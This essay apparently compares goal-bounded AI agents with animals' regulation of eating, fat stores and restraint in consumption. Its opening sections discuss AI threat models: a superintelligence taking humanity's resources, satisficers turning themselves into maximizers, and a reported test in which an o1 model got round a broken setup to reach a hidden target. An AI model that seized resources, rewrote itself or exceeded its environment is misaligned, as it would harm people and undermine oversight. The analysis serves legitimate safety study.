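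For a superintelligence, leaving people their resources might be riskier than taking them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could see people as a threat even if they didn't compete with it, since they might build a rival superintelligence. Taking their resources would then make the AI safer, so it could benefit from taking them even if it had no other use for them. Whether taking or leaving the resources is riskier depends on how far ahead of everyone else the AI is.

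A check must also come while the agent can still act on the result, or it won't improve the chance of success. An agent that wants the car to be red at noon on Friday has no use for checks on Friday afternoon. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a related exception in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an agent that cares only about the near future need not want to control everything.

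The same analysis applies to oxygen. A canister beside the bed would slightly reduce the risk of suffocating in a fire, so in principle the want for oxygen is never fully satisfied. Most people don't buy one because the extra safety isn't worth the money and trouble. Oxygen looks like a satiable want partly because the expense and trouble stop people from buying more long before the risk is gone.

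### Defending the result forever

After painting the car, the AI could build defenses to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with even one thing to protect until the end of time would want to gather matter for defenses against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

This argument can be stronger than the one about doubt, because the benefits of further defense may grow. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone repaints the car, so that it stays red for a million years on average. Halving the yearly risk adds another million years, and halving it again adds two million. If each halving takes about the same amount of resources, an agent that values every year the car is red equally gains more from each halving than from the one before.

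An agent that discounts the future gains very little from halving the risk. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each year counts for 1% less than the year before, and the entire future is worth about as much as 100 red years now. Halving the risk adds less than two days to that total. Such an agent would not defend against aliens that might arrive in a million years unless doing so took no resources.

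An agent can finish painting a car red, but it can never fully satisfy the goal of keeping the car red forever, because no finite amount of defense guarantees success. A designer could try to give an AI only goals it can finish, but people who ask for a red car usually want it to stay red for a while. An instruction to keep the car red for the next ten years would meet that need and still give the agent no reason to prepare for the distant future.

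### Satisficers that build maximizers

The agents discussed so far all look for the best plan. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, so it doesn't need to pursue the last bit of certainty. Armstrong argues that it may do so anyway, by turning itself into a maximizer.

Armstrong's satisficer is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it is satisfied when it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So by the satisficer's own measure, having a maximizer with the same utility function around is at least as good as having another satisficer. If the satisficer's plan is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, the easiest way to reach the target is to turn itself into a maximizer, which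 then carries out the plan. Commenters added that it could also build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the satisficer was satisfied.

One commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. Holding out for the 10, as a maximizer would, raises that to exactly 9, so she becomes a maximizer before the toss.

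Sally has this problem only because she decides one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 without changing how she makes other decisions. She would then act just as a maximizer does in this game, but in an easier game several strategies would reach the target, and she could pick among them in her usual way.

Arbital describes a more general weakness of satisficing, which is that it permits extreme plans. If an AI may use any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car, it may also use one with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme that plan is. A satisficer would accept keeping its present way of choosing, but it would also accept switching to another, including maximizing. The theorem about satisficers that pick at random also relies on this freedom to choose any option that meets the threshold.

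That freedom permits a satisficer to build a maximizer, but whether it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that a satisficer that prefers the plan requiring the least work isn't safe either. A very lazy person who saw an easy way to create a harder-working mind might hand all the work to it.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to count everything its creations use as its own consumption. Building an unlimited maximizer would then count as using more resources than any other available plan. Arbital describes something close to this as the main unsolved part of the problem. The agent would have to recognize every optimizing process it starts, and it is unclear what counts as one, since even installing a thermostat makes part of the world hold a particular temperature.

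In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce such restraint. They think a mind that pushes toward an outcome has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. They predict that penalizing excessive effort in training would give the AI "something like a surface patch" that would fail at superintelligence. They base this forecast on lessons from past research rather than on a proof.

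Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test as evidence that training already produces persistence. An early version of OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the server and had it print the text. It went well outside the expected route but took only what it needed for one finite task. In an online discussion about how AI models could come to have open-ended goals, Young (2026) observes that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". Young adds that the idea that an AI would become a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty has no empirical basis so far.

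### Bounded utility, cheap goals and set points

Discussions of satiable goals often conflate three properties: the utility function is bounded, so no outcome's utility can exceed a fixed limit; an agent can achieve the goal with few resources; and the goal has a set point, so an excess is bad as well as a shortage. A goal can have the first property without the other two, as these examples of an agent that makes n paperclips show.

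| Utility | Bounded? | Cheap to achieve? | Is excess bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/(n + 1) | Yes | Nearly, but never fully | No |
| 1 if n is at least 10, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 if n is at least 10^40, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 if n is 9 or 10, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed the utility n/(n + 1), which gives 0.99 for 99 paperclips. The agent still gains from every further paperclip, so it stops only when the drawbacks of making another outweigh the gain. An agent that needs 10^40 paperclips could in principle be satisfied and still use up everything on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about an AI that wants only a few solar systems. It would begin on Earth, and the most direct way to get the rest would be to extract Earth's resources first.

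A ceiling on utility also differs from Armstrong's target for expected utility. A gamble with a 10^(−100) chance of producing 10^101 paperclips produces ten on average, so Armstrong's satisficer, with its target of nine, would accept it. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would regard the gamble as almost worthless and make nine instead.

The last goal in the table has a set point, which limits the amount of the product but not the energy that goes into maintaining it. A commenter in the same discussion proposed a version of this goal and noted that such an agent would refuse to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, because that would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied that it was still a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Both were right, because the agent has no reason to make extra paperclips but still maximizes its chance of having 9 or 10. It could therefore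 put a great deal of energy into counting and guarding them.

Limiting resource use requires a goal that refers to the resources themselves. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes an agent that tries to complete a task while using little computing power. Searching for a better plan also uses computing power, so at some point further search uses more than it is likely to save. Such an agent can maximize its expected utility and still behave mildly. A proposal on Arbital combines a small, clearly achievable goal with a penalty for side effects and a limit on how hard the agent optimizes. With the penalty alone, an agent could go to extremes to reduce its side effects to exactly zero.

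Some animals may have a set point for a resource itself. Body fat is stored energy, and an animal that eats less after gaining weight is reducing its store, even though the extra fat could keep it alive in a famine.

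## Models and experiments on how much animals eat and store

An animal with plenty of food stops eating before the food runs out, and over months it usually keeps its body fat within a limited range. Biologists explain this restraint mainly by the disadvantages of fat in the wild, above all a greater danger from predators. Captive animals and people in rich countries face few of these disadvantages, so their weight can show whether the restraint persists without them.

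### How a meal ends

When food stretches the stomach wall, nerve endings there send signals up the vagus nerve to the brainstem, which reduces eating. Cutting the nerve below the diaphragm completely blocks this effect, according to *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways* (2026). When fat and protein reach the upper small intestine, it releases cholecystokinin (CCK), a hormone that acts on the same nerve and makes meals smaller and shorter. People ate more, felt hungrier and took longer to feel full when researchers blocked their CCK receptors, according to studies described in *Plant-Based Diets as a Therapeutic Strategy for Obesity* (2026). As the stomach empties, it releases more ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger, and eventually the next meal begins.

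Body fat plays little part in this cycle. *The evolution of body fatness* (Speakman, 2018) reports scans of six mice taken every two hours over a day and a night. The mice ate most of their food in the dark, but their body fat changed little, and it fell during the first four hours of feeding. Speakman compares the food in the gut and the carbohydrate in the liver and muscles to a current account used for daily needs, and fat to a savings account that slowly grows or shrinks with any surplus or shortfall. A full stomach therefore explains why a cat leaves food in its bowl tonight, but it doesn't explain what keeps the cat from getting slightly fatter every day.

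### Animals without leptin

Fat cells release the hormone leptin in proportion to the amount of fat in the body. Researchers had evidence of such a signal decades before anyone identified it. Speakman recounts that in 1959 Hervey surgically joined pairs of rats so that they shared a blood supply. One rat in each pair had damage to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite. That rat overate and became obese. Its partner, exposed to the signals from the extra fat, ate less and became much thinner.

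A single mutation prevents ob/ob mice from making leptin. They eat far more than other mice, use less energy and become extremely obese. People who cannot make leptin are always ravenous, and leptin injections reverse the condition. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, suggest that these mice and people are in a state of perceived starvation. An animal's restraint in eating thus depends on a signal that its fat stores are adequate, and one broken gene can remove that signal while the stores keep growing.

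Leptin is less effective at limiting weight gain. Extra leptin has little effect on most obese people, who already have high levels of it. Many researchers call this leptin resistance and regard it as a fault. Speakman and Elmquist argue instead that leptin mainly signals when fat is too low, and that some other system responds when fat is too high. In *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* (2023), Jansson, Anesten and colleagues think this other system may depend on gravity. When they implanted heavy capsules in mice, the mice lost body mass to compensate. Obese mice responded more strongly than lean ones, whereas leptin reduced weight only in lean mice. Jansson and colleagues propose that cells in the weight-bearing bones sense the load, but acknowledge that stress could also explain the weight loss.

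### What fat costs

Speakman and Elmquist compare fat to the sea walls that protect Japan from tsunamis. The 2011 tsunami breached many of these walls, but building them higher would have been expensive. A single wall at Kamaishi, 1.2 km long and 5 m high, cost $1.5 billion, and protecting Japan's 22,000 km of similar coast in the same way would cost about $27 trillion. The cost of a wall rises faster than its height, while each extra meter helps only against rarer tsunamis. Similarly, a heavier animal uses more energy to move and grows more lean tissue, which burns energy even at rest, while each extra gram of fat helps only in longer and rarer shortages.

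This argument explains why an animal would not work to store more, but not why it would reduce a store it already has. For that, the extra fat has to do harm. Biologists have mostly studied the harm from predation. A heavier bird takes off more slowly and maneuvers less well, and a fatter animal may have to spend more time out looking for food. According to a University of Bristol summary of work on this trade-off, differences in fat between bats, carnivores and rodents match how hard it is for each group to carry. Bats have to fly with their fat, while carnivores spend much of their time resting.

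Speakman models the trade-off with two risks of death. If F is the amount of fat, disease becomes less deadly as F rises, because sick animals eat little and live off their reserves. Predation becomes more deadly:

total risk = a × e^(−bF) + c × e^(gF)

Here a and c set the size of the two risks, and b and g set how quickly each one changes with fat. The total is lowest where one more gram adds as much risk from predators as it removes from disease:

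best F = ln(ab / cg) / (b + g)

With a = 1, b = 0.3, c = 0.123 and g = 0.2, the best reserve for an animal about the size of a mouse is 5 g. The formula also gives the best reserve when one of the risks changes.

| Change | Best reserve |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 g |
| Disease risk doubles | 6.4 g |
| Predation risk doubles | 3.6 g |
| Predation risk falls to a tenth | 9.6 g |
| Predation risk falls to a thousandth | 18.8 g |
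| No predation | No upper limit |

The reserve grows with the logarithm of the change, as it did for the agent that kept checking its painted car. In the last row, the reserve has no limit because this model leaves out every other drawback of fat.

McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015), in *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, include the damage that obesity does to health in their model, and assume that animals store fat to protect against starvation rather than disease. In their main example, the best level of reserves under normal conditions is 0.20, in arbitrary units. It rises to 0.25 if food shortages become twice as common, and falls to 0.17 if predation doubles or to 0.18 if fat becomes twice as harmful to health.

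### Ducks under attack

In *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011) tested the prediction about predators. They kept 42 common teal and 28 tufted ducks in outdoor aviaries, in groups of 14, with unlimited food. To imitate a predator, they drove a radio-controlled car at the ducks until the birds took off. They did this in 15-minute sessions, two or four times a day depending on the group, for a week. They repeated this three times over the winter and left one control group of each species undisturbed.

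| Group | Average weight loss per week of disturbance |
|---|---|
| Teal, undisturbed | 19 g |
| Teal, two sessions a day | 45 g |
| Teal, four sessions a day | 57 g |
| Tufted ducks, undisturbed | 36 g |
| Tufted ducks, four sessions a day | 117 g |

The undisturbed birds probably lost weight because the researchers caught and weighed them too. The disturbed birds ate less than usual, even though the chases took up at most an hour a day and both species feed mainly at night. Their appetite returned once the chases stopped. Flying does not seem to explain the disturbed birds' weight loss, because the tufted ducks lost the most weight in the week when they flew least. Birds that were heavier for their wing area at the start lost more weight, and the birds finished each week at about the same ratio of weight to wing area. This suggests they were adjusting toward a weight at which they could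 escape more easily.

Each treatment in the experiment had only one aviary per species, so some of the difference between treatments could come from the aviaries or the groups. Zimmer and colleagues also weighed the ducks without measuring their fat. But the birds cut their reserves while they had unlimited food, so scarcity cannot have stopped them from eating.

### Starlings and chickadees with unreliable food

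If fat protects against shortages, animals should store more of it when food becomes unreliable. Bateson and Pepper (2023) call this the insurance hypothesis and review the evidence for it in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*. In one experiment, a control group of European starlings had unlimited food for 19 weeks. Researchers gave a second group the same food but removed it for five hours at a random time on five days a week. By week 19, the second group was about 2.7% heavier relative to the controls, although its birds ate slightly less in total.

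In four shorter experiments, starlings first had reliable food for a week. In three of them, researchers then removed the food each day during 12 of 20 periods, chosen at random and each lasting 20 minutes. In the fourth, the birds had to peck a key for food, and the key stopped working every time. The starlings gained about 3% in weight within a week while eating about 13% less, so they must have saved energy in other ways. In the 19-week experiment, the birds with unreliable food regrew feathers more slowly, and the protective ends of the chromosomes in their blood cells shortened faster. They seem to have built up fat partly by using less energy to maintain their bodies.

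Black-capped chickadees can also gain weight when their food becomes unreliable. In a 2017 experiment by Cornelius and colleagues, which Speakman cites, the birds increased their fat reserves while parts of their immune function declined. Zebra finches do not show this effect. Starlings gained weight when researchers unpredictably cut their feeding time by 29%, but lost weight when the cut was 40%.

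Speakman rejects the insurance hypothesis because of a review of 178 studies in which researchers gave extra food to wild mammals. Under the hypothesis, a more reliable supply should have made the animals leaner, but most often they gained weight. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*, also treat this result as evidence against the hypothesis. But extra food also lets animals spend less time foraging, which exposes them to fewer predators and makes extra fat less dangerous, as Speakman recognizes. The starling experiments are a better test because the birds gained weight without getting more to eat.

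Speakman proposes instead that fat protects mainly against disease. Red grouse that researchers infected with a parasitic worm ate about a third less and used 83% less energy on activity. Among elderly people with pneumonia, 19.4% of underweight patients died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of obese patients. The patient comparison is weaker evidence because illness can itself make people thin. The two explanations are compatible, since fat helps an animal that cannot eat, whether because it is sick or because food is unavailable.

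### One target or two limits

Speakman thinks an animal has a lower and an upper limit on its body fat and does not respond to changes between them. Below the lower limit it becomes hungry and saves energy, and above the upper limit it eats less. Predation affects only the upper limit. About two million years ago, human ancestors acquired tools and fire and began living in larger groups, so predators became less of a threat. Mutations that raised the upper limit then did little harm and could spread by chance. This "drifty gene" hypothesis would explain why some people become obese while others in the same surroundings do not.

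Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, reached a different conclusion with a computer model. At each step, an animal either forages or rests. Foraging exposes it to predators, and finding food depends partly on luck. The animal survives longest if it forages when its reserves are at or below a single threshold and rests when they are above it. An animal in this model has no reason to be indifferent to its reserves, because every change in them affects its chances of starving later or being killed by a predator.

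The model has two thresholds only if switching between activities is itself dangerous, for example because the animal has to cross open ground to reach its food. The animal then feeds and rests in long bouts. Both thresholds depend on the risks of starvation and predation, so a drop in predation raises them together. This would make everyone somewhat fatter, whereas Speakman's hypothesis predicts a growing minority of very heavy people.

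Speakman's 2018 paper replies to these criticisms and replaces starvation with disease as the main reason for the lower limit. It points out that no known animal starts and stops its meals according to its fat level, as the animal in the rival model does. It also argues that human body weights have a long tail at the heavy end, which linked thresholds do not predict. The long tail is a good objection to linked thresholds as an explanation of human obesity, but it is weaker evidence for a zone of indifference, because people with many different single targets could produce the same tail.

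The revision also explains how a zone of indifference could arise. In the mouse-sized example above, the total risk of death stays within about 5% of its minimum between 3.75 and 6.32 g of fat. Speakman assumes that natural selection cannot act on smaller differences in risk. A much narrower range would require risks that change very steeply with fat. In one example, deaths from disease would have to fall 729,000-fold as fat rises from 1 g to 10 g.

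The 5% assumption is questionable. Elsewhere in the same paper, Speakman calculates that a gene with an advantage of 0.5% per famine would spread from one person to the whole population in 6,000 famines. A 5% difference in the risk of death may therefore be large enough for selection to act on. Speakman also argues, more convincingly, that the best reserve changes with the local predators and diseases, and that no animal can track it exactly.

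Observations of people have not settled whether the body regulates weight around a set point or only keeps it between two limits. Americans gain an average of 0.3 to 0.5 kg over the winter holidays and do not lose it afterward. Speakman and Elmquist count this as evidence for two limits. A review of 32 controlled feeding studies favored a set point over no regulation, but it did not consider a model with two limits. Speakman proposes testing the two models by recording animals' weights every day. If animals have a set point, gains should tend to be followed by losses, but an animal between two limits should show no such pattern.

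Both models imply that the upper end of the range is less secure than the lower end. In Higginson and colleagues' simulations, survival drops steeply when the threshold is too low but only slowly when it is too high, so evolution puts less pressure on animals to avoid excess fat than to avoid too little. Higginson and colleagues conclude that very tasty food could easily override the controls.

### When food is always abundant

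McNamara and colleagues ask what happens when food never runs out for an animal adapted to occasional gluts. In the wild, an animal that fattens up on a fruiting tree can afterward rest in safety and live off its fat. More fat allows a longer rest but worsens the animal's health. They prove that the animal should fatten until its risk of death while resting equals its risk in ordinary life. While the risk at rest is lower, resting with the extra fat is safer than going back to foraging.

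In the main example, the target is 0.20 in normal conditions and 0.50 during a glut. If food is always abundant, the animal stays at 0.50. No predator threatens it, but its death rate from obesity is about 15 times what it was before, and almost as high as the earlier death rate from all causes. Doubling the harm from fat barely changes this death rate, because the target falls to 0.40. The target also depends on danger. If predators disappeared and the animals had time to adapt, the target would be 0.24 under the same equations, both in normal conditions and during a glut.

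Predators have opposite roles in the two theories of obesity. In this model, they are the reason animals fatten so much when they can, whereas in Speakman's they kept fat down, and the upper limit on fat drifted upward after they stopped being a threat. That drift has gone on for two million years, which is 70,000 to 100,000 human generations by Wu and Xu's count.

Captive animals do not all become obese when they have unlimited food. The starlings with a constant supply stayed lighter than those with interruptions, and laboratory rats match their intake closely to their needs, even in the cold or while nursing young. Mice on a high-fat diet do become fat, so the kind of food matters. Higginson and colleagues cite studies that seem to show domesticated and feral animals becoming heavier over time, but those studies often did not weigh the same animals repeatedly, so they cannot show whether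 an individual gained weight and then stopped.

A stable weight doesn't prove that the body has a target weight either. Speakman gives the example of a person who starts eating an extra 240 kJ apple every day. The person gains weight, and the larger body burns more energy. Once it burns an extra 240 kJ a day, the gain stops, even if nothing in the body regulates weight. Hunger after a fast is better evidence, because animals that have lost weight typically overeat until they regain it. People and animals that researchers have overfed also tend to lose the extra weight once the overfeeding stops, but unless their appetite drops, this could happen just because their larger bodies burn more energy.

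An internal limit on fat often remains even when food is unlimited, as it did in the ducks and starlings. But past dangers shaped its level, which may no longer suit the animal. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men carry enough fat to survive about three weeks without food, and women about six. Some very obese people have survived medically supervised fasts of up to 382 days. Speakman and Elmquist point out that no known disease or seasonal shortage would require such a reserve. Yet fewer than 40% of Americans are obese after half a century of abundant food, so most people still have a limit.

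### Animals that store food outside their bodies

A chipmunk can avoid the burden of carrying fat by hoarding acorns. According to Speakman, it can add up to 4,600 kJ of acorns to its winter cache in a day. In ten days at that rate, it would store 46,000 kJ, as much energy as in about 1.2 kg of fat, which is more than ten times the animal's weight. Body fat, in contrast, reaches a limit at about 40% of body weight. Red squirrels and pikas also store food for the winter.

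Hoarded food does not slow an animal escaping a predator, so the main explanation for a limit on body fat does not apply to it. But gathering food still takes time and can be dangerous, other animals steal from the cache, and fungi and bacteria spoil it. Theft and spoilage alone could stop a cache from growing. If 1% of the contents disappeared every day, the cache of a chipmunk that added 4,600 kJ daily would level off at 460,000 kJ. This limit would be external, because the chipmunk would still be gathering food.

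Speakman's estimate is the highest daily amount multiplied by ten, so it doesn't show whether chipmunks have an internal limit. A chipmunk might stop when its cache is large enough, or it might hoard until the season ends, however much it has. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by providing unlimited acorns next to the burrow and removing part of the cache from some animals. A chipmunk with a target would stop at some level and replace what the researchers took. One that responded only to the season would gather just as fast with a full burrow as with an empty one, and would store more in a longer autumn.

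Neither Speakman nor Speakman and Elmquist report such a test. In criticizing the single-threshold model of body fat, Speakman wrote that "there are no animals that have the indefinite accumulation behaviour." That may well be true of fat, but it is still an open question for hoarded food.

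## Simulations and laboratory evolution of restrained consumption

An animal protects itself if it stops eating once it is full or once more fat would make it easy prey. Biologists have also asked whether consumers can evolve to take less than they could so that their food supply lasts. Such restraint is harder to explain because it benefits every consumer that shares the supply, including those that take as much as they can. Simulations and experiments with microbes suggest that it can evolve, mostly where consumers and their offspring stay close together.

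### The case against restraint

Suppose all the beetles on an island eat slowly enough for the plants to regrow. A mutant appears that eats faster and leaves 10% more offspring per generation. If one beetle in a thousand eats this way, its descendants will make up half the population after about 73 generations. The plants may then collapse and starve every beetle, but by that time few slow eaters are left to benefit from their restraint. A cautious firm can lose out similarly if a more aggressive one buys it.

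The ecologist Slobodkin proposed that predators evolve to be prudent, eating enough to sustain their population but not so much that they endanger it. As Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022) recount in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, Slobodkin had noticed that energy passes from one level of a natural food chain to the next about as efficiently as people can manage when they harvest grazers in the laboratory. In 1973, Maynard Smith and Slatkin objected that prudence would need group selection, in which restrained groups outlast greedy ones, and they thought this unlikely. An encyclopedia of ecology made much the same criticism more than 30 years later.

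The dismissal left unexplained how predators and prey coexist. A consumer's basic reproduction number, R, is the average number of offspring it leaves when its food is untouched and it has no competitors. If R is below 1, the population dies out. In the simplest model with one prey species, the consumers reduce the prey to 1/R of its natural abundance, so an R of 2 leaves half the prey and an R of 100 leaves 1%. In a more realistic model, a high R also causes large swings in numbers that soon wipe out the prey and then the consumer. Stable coexistence in that model requires R to stay within a roughly tenfold range. Because there are so many ways to hunt and to hide, Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg would expect R to vary far more than a hundredfold if nothing adjusted it. Many biologists assume that physical limits on hunting keep R down, but the alternative is that selection does.

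### How separate patches protect slow feeders

If the island is divided into many valleys with little movement between them, fast eaters still displace slow ones within a valley. But the plants there soon run out, and nearly all the beetles that starve are fast eaters. A population of slow eaters survives longer and sends out colonists for longer, and some of these settle in the empty valleys once the plants have regrown.

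Whether slow eaters stay ahead of fast eaters depends on how much they move between valleys. In an invented example, a slow-eating valley lasts 20 generations and founds 0.1 new colonies per generation, for a total of 2. A fast-eating valley founds 0.3 per generation but lasts only five generations, for a total of 1.5, so the slow eaters are ahead. But if fast eaters invade and take over one slow-eating valley in 60 each generation, the slow total also falls to 1.5. In practice even less movement would erase the slow eaters' lead, because the fast eaters also gain the valleys they take over. Too little movement is also dangerous, because nobody recolonizes the empty valleys.

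This looks like the group selection that Maynard Smith and Slatkin thought unlikely, but it can also be described as kin selection, since beetles in the same valley tend to be relatives. The two methods give the same answer where both apply, so it is hard to dismiss prudence just because it needs group selection. Wild, Gardner and West (2009) apply kin selection to parasites, which are consumers that feed on their hosts. They argue that a parasite with limited dispersal evolves to do less harm because of the effects on itself and its relatives, without any group-level adaptation.

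### Viruses that evolve on bacteria

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested how migration affects phages, viruses that infect bacteria. They spread the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the phage T4 over a large network of small cultures. Any one culture was likely to die out, but migrants from others could restart it. One treatment allowed migration only over short distances, while the other left it unrestricted.

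Two kinds of phage evolved. "Rapacious" phages displaced "prudent" ones when both shared the same bacteria, but prudent phages were more productive on their own. Prudent phages dominated when migration was restricted and rapacious ones evolved when it was not, so the pattern of migration alone could determine whether restraint survived. In a follow-up study, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) linked the rapacious type to mutations in a single gene, which were more common under unrestricted migration. As with leptin in mice, a change in one gene can be enough to remove restraint.

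Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015), in *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, measured the advantage of restraint in a virus. The phage λ can either kill a cell or lie dormant in it and get copied whenever the cell divides. The ordinary form kills about 40% of the cells it newly infects, and a mutant kills 96%. Berngruber and colleagues put equal numbers of cells carrying each form onto a film of uninfected bacteria. When they left the film undisturbed, the mutant's fitness relative to the ordinary phage fell about 100-fold in the first day. When they mixed the film under liquid for 24 hours, the mutant's relative fitness rose about fivefold. Shorter or drier mixing gave results in between.

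The mutant did badly partly because it exhausted the bacteria and partly because the ordinary phage made nearby cells unavailable to it. A cell with a dormant λ inside is largely immune to a second infection. In effect, the ordinary phage held on to its food supply, which an ordinary predator cannot do with prey it leaves uneaten.

*Social Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán, 2020) describes a form of restraint in a phage called ID11, which evolved in a spatially structured setting to attach to bacteria less efficiently. Slower attachment gave the bacteria more time to multiply before infection, and the phage spread further. Similarly, in an experiment described in *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* (2018), an insect virus became less infectious the less freely its host larvae could move.

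### Restraint among competing bacteria

Fast growth can also backfire without overeating, by helping a competitor. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, worked with three strains of *E. coli*. One produces a poison that kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a resistant strain, and the resistant strain outgrows the poison-producing strain. If the resistant strain grows faster, it displaces more of the poison-producing strain, so more of the sensitive strain survives and displaces the resistant strain.

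Nahum and colleagues grew the bacteria in 96-well plates, diluting each well into fresh medium every 12 hours. They ran five replicates of each of three treatments: all three strains with migration only between neighboring wells, all three strains with migration between any wells, and the resistant strain alone with migration only between neighboring wells. At the end, they took eight samples of the resistant strain from each replicate and made them compete with the strain's ancestor. The samples from the first treatment were the weakest competitors, which indicates that restraint required both the other strains and local migration.

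Restraint seems to have evolved because fast-growing resistant bacteria tended to lose their own patch, not because useful mutations spread slowly when bacteria can move only to the next well. The resistant strain grown alone faced the same restriction on movement and became a stronger competitor. The number of cell divisions also did not differ significantly between treatments. In simulations, shuffling the wells that held only resistant bacteria raised their growth rate, though nothing else about the community changed.

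### An experiment that favored fast killers

Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) obtained a less encouraging result in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*. They started with phages that took about 29 minutes to kill a bacterium and others that took about 37. The fast killers won when both types infected the same cell, but they were worse at reaching new hosts. They set up 24 populations of 12 wells each. In half the populations, each well had one type of phage, so all the phages in a well were close relatives. In the other half, each well had one fast and one slow type. Within each half, some populations grew for 8 hours between transfers and the others for 24, by which time uninfected bacteria were scarcer.

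After three transfers, or about 20 phage generations, the phage populations with scarce bacteria took about 28 minutes to kill a bacterium, whether or not the phages in a well were related. Slow killers did better only when bacteria were less scarce and each well began with a single type of phage. The average killing time in those populations was about 31 minutes. So grouping relatives together did not protect slow killing when bacteria were scarce, which is when one might most expect restraint to help.

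The experiment is a limited test of the patch argument. Leggett and colleagues added about a million phages per bacterium, which made competition within each cell unusually intense. They also pooled all the wells of a population at every transfer, so the phages did not stay in separate local groups. They describe the fast killers as prudent in their own way, because these phages transmit less and so use up the supply of hosts more slowly. This stretches the meaning of "prudent", but their result does show that how fast a parasite kills one host is a poor guide to how fast it exhausts all of them.

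### Predators with many kinds of prey

Models with one predator and one prey predict that predators wipe out their prey in one place after another. Ecologists know of such cases but regard them as curiosities. Most predators eat several kinds of prey, and Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg show how such a diet can produce restraint without cycles of boom and bust.

Their mechanism is apparent competition, in which two prey species harm each other by feeding the same predator. A predator that can live on its second-best prey stays numerous when its favorite becomes rare, so it can drive the favorite extinct. The table applies their equations to an invented case with two prey species. It scales attack rates so that a predator with a rate of 1 on a single untouched prey species just replaces itself. R is then the sum of the attack rates on the prey species present.

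| | Restrained predator | Aggressive predator |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate on favorite prey | 2 | 6 |
| Attack rate on second prey | 1 | 3 |
| R on arrival | 3 | 9 |
| Favorite prey left | 20% | None |
| Second prey left | 60% | 33% |
| R afterward | 3 | 3 |

The aggressive predator attacks all its prey three times as hard, but once its favorite prey is gone, its R is no higher than the restrained predator's. If a disease later wiped out the second prey species, the aggressive predator would starve, while the restrained one could live on its favorite prey.

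The full model represents one patch among many. It starts with 20 prey species and 10 predators, and new species keep trying to invade. Each new predator inherits its general aggressiveness from a predator already present, with a random change. The community grows to about 260 prey and 147 predator species. Aggressiveness settles at the same level even when the starting values differ 100-fold, so the simulated system returns to this state, as Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires. The average R of a new predator is about 17 in the full model and 7 in a simplified version. These figures are modest only compared with the enormous possible range.

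More aggressive predators die out sooner, but they also invade more easily. On their own, these two effects would favor a level of aggression high enough that the number of prey species would decline until no predator could survive. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg avoid this by assuming that about 80% of mutations make a predator less aggressive, because random changes usually damage a trait. Restraint in the model therefore depends partly on mutations steadily reducing hunting ability. The mechanism also fails if predators always choose the best possible diet, but it still works if they switch moderately between prey.

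### Checks against field data

The model implies that R should stay within limits in nature. Fisheries scientists measure a related quantity, steepness, which is the number of young fish a stock produces at 20% of its unfished size divided by the number it produces when unfished. Estimates cluster near 0.8, which nobody had explained. In the model, steepness equals (1 + 4R)/25, so 0.8 corresponds to an R of about 4.75. This conversion is rough because the estimates usually assume a curve with a different shape from the model's.

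A second prediction is that an overaggressive invader should multiply, deplete its prey, level off and then collapse from an apparently minor cause. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg found all or part of this sequence in four species. American signal crayfish collapsed in 41% of the 44 Swedish lakes in one study, after an average of 10.8 years. Argentine ants disappeared from 40% of 150 sites in New Zealand. Lionfish declined by more than three-quarters in parts of the northern Gulf of Mexico between 2017 and 2019, and a comb jellyfish in the Black Sea fell about fivefold over three years. These cases are illustrations, and Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg acknowledge that only a systematic review could show how common the pattern is. Some cases also have other possible explanations. The lionfish had a skin disease, for example, though their decline continued after the disease peaked.

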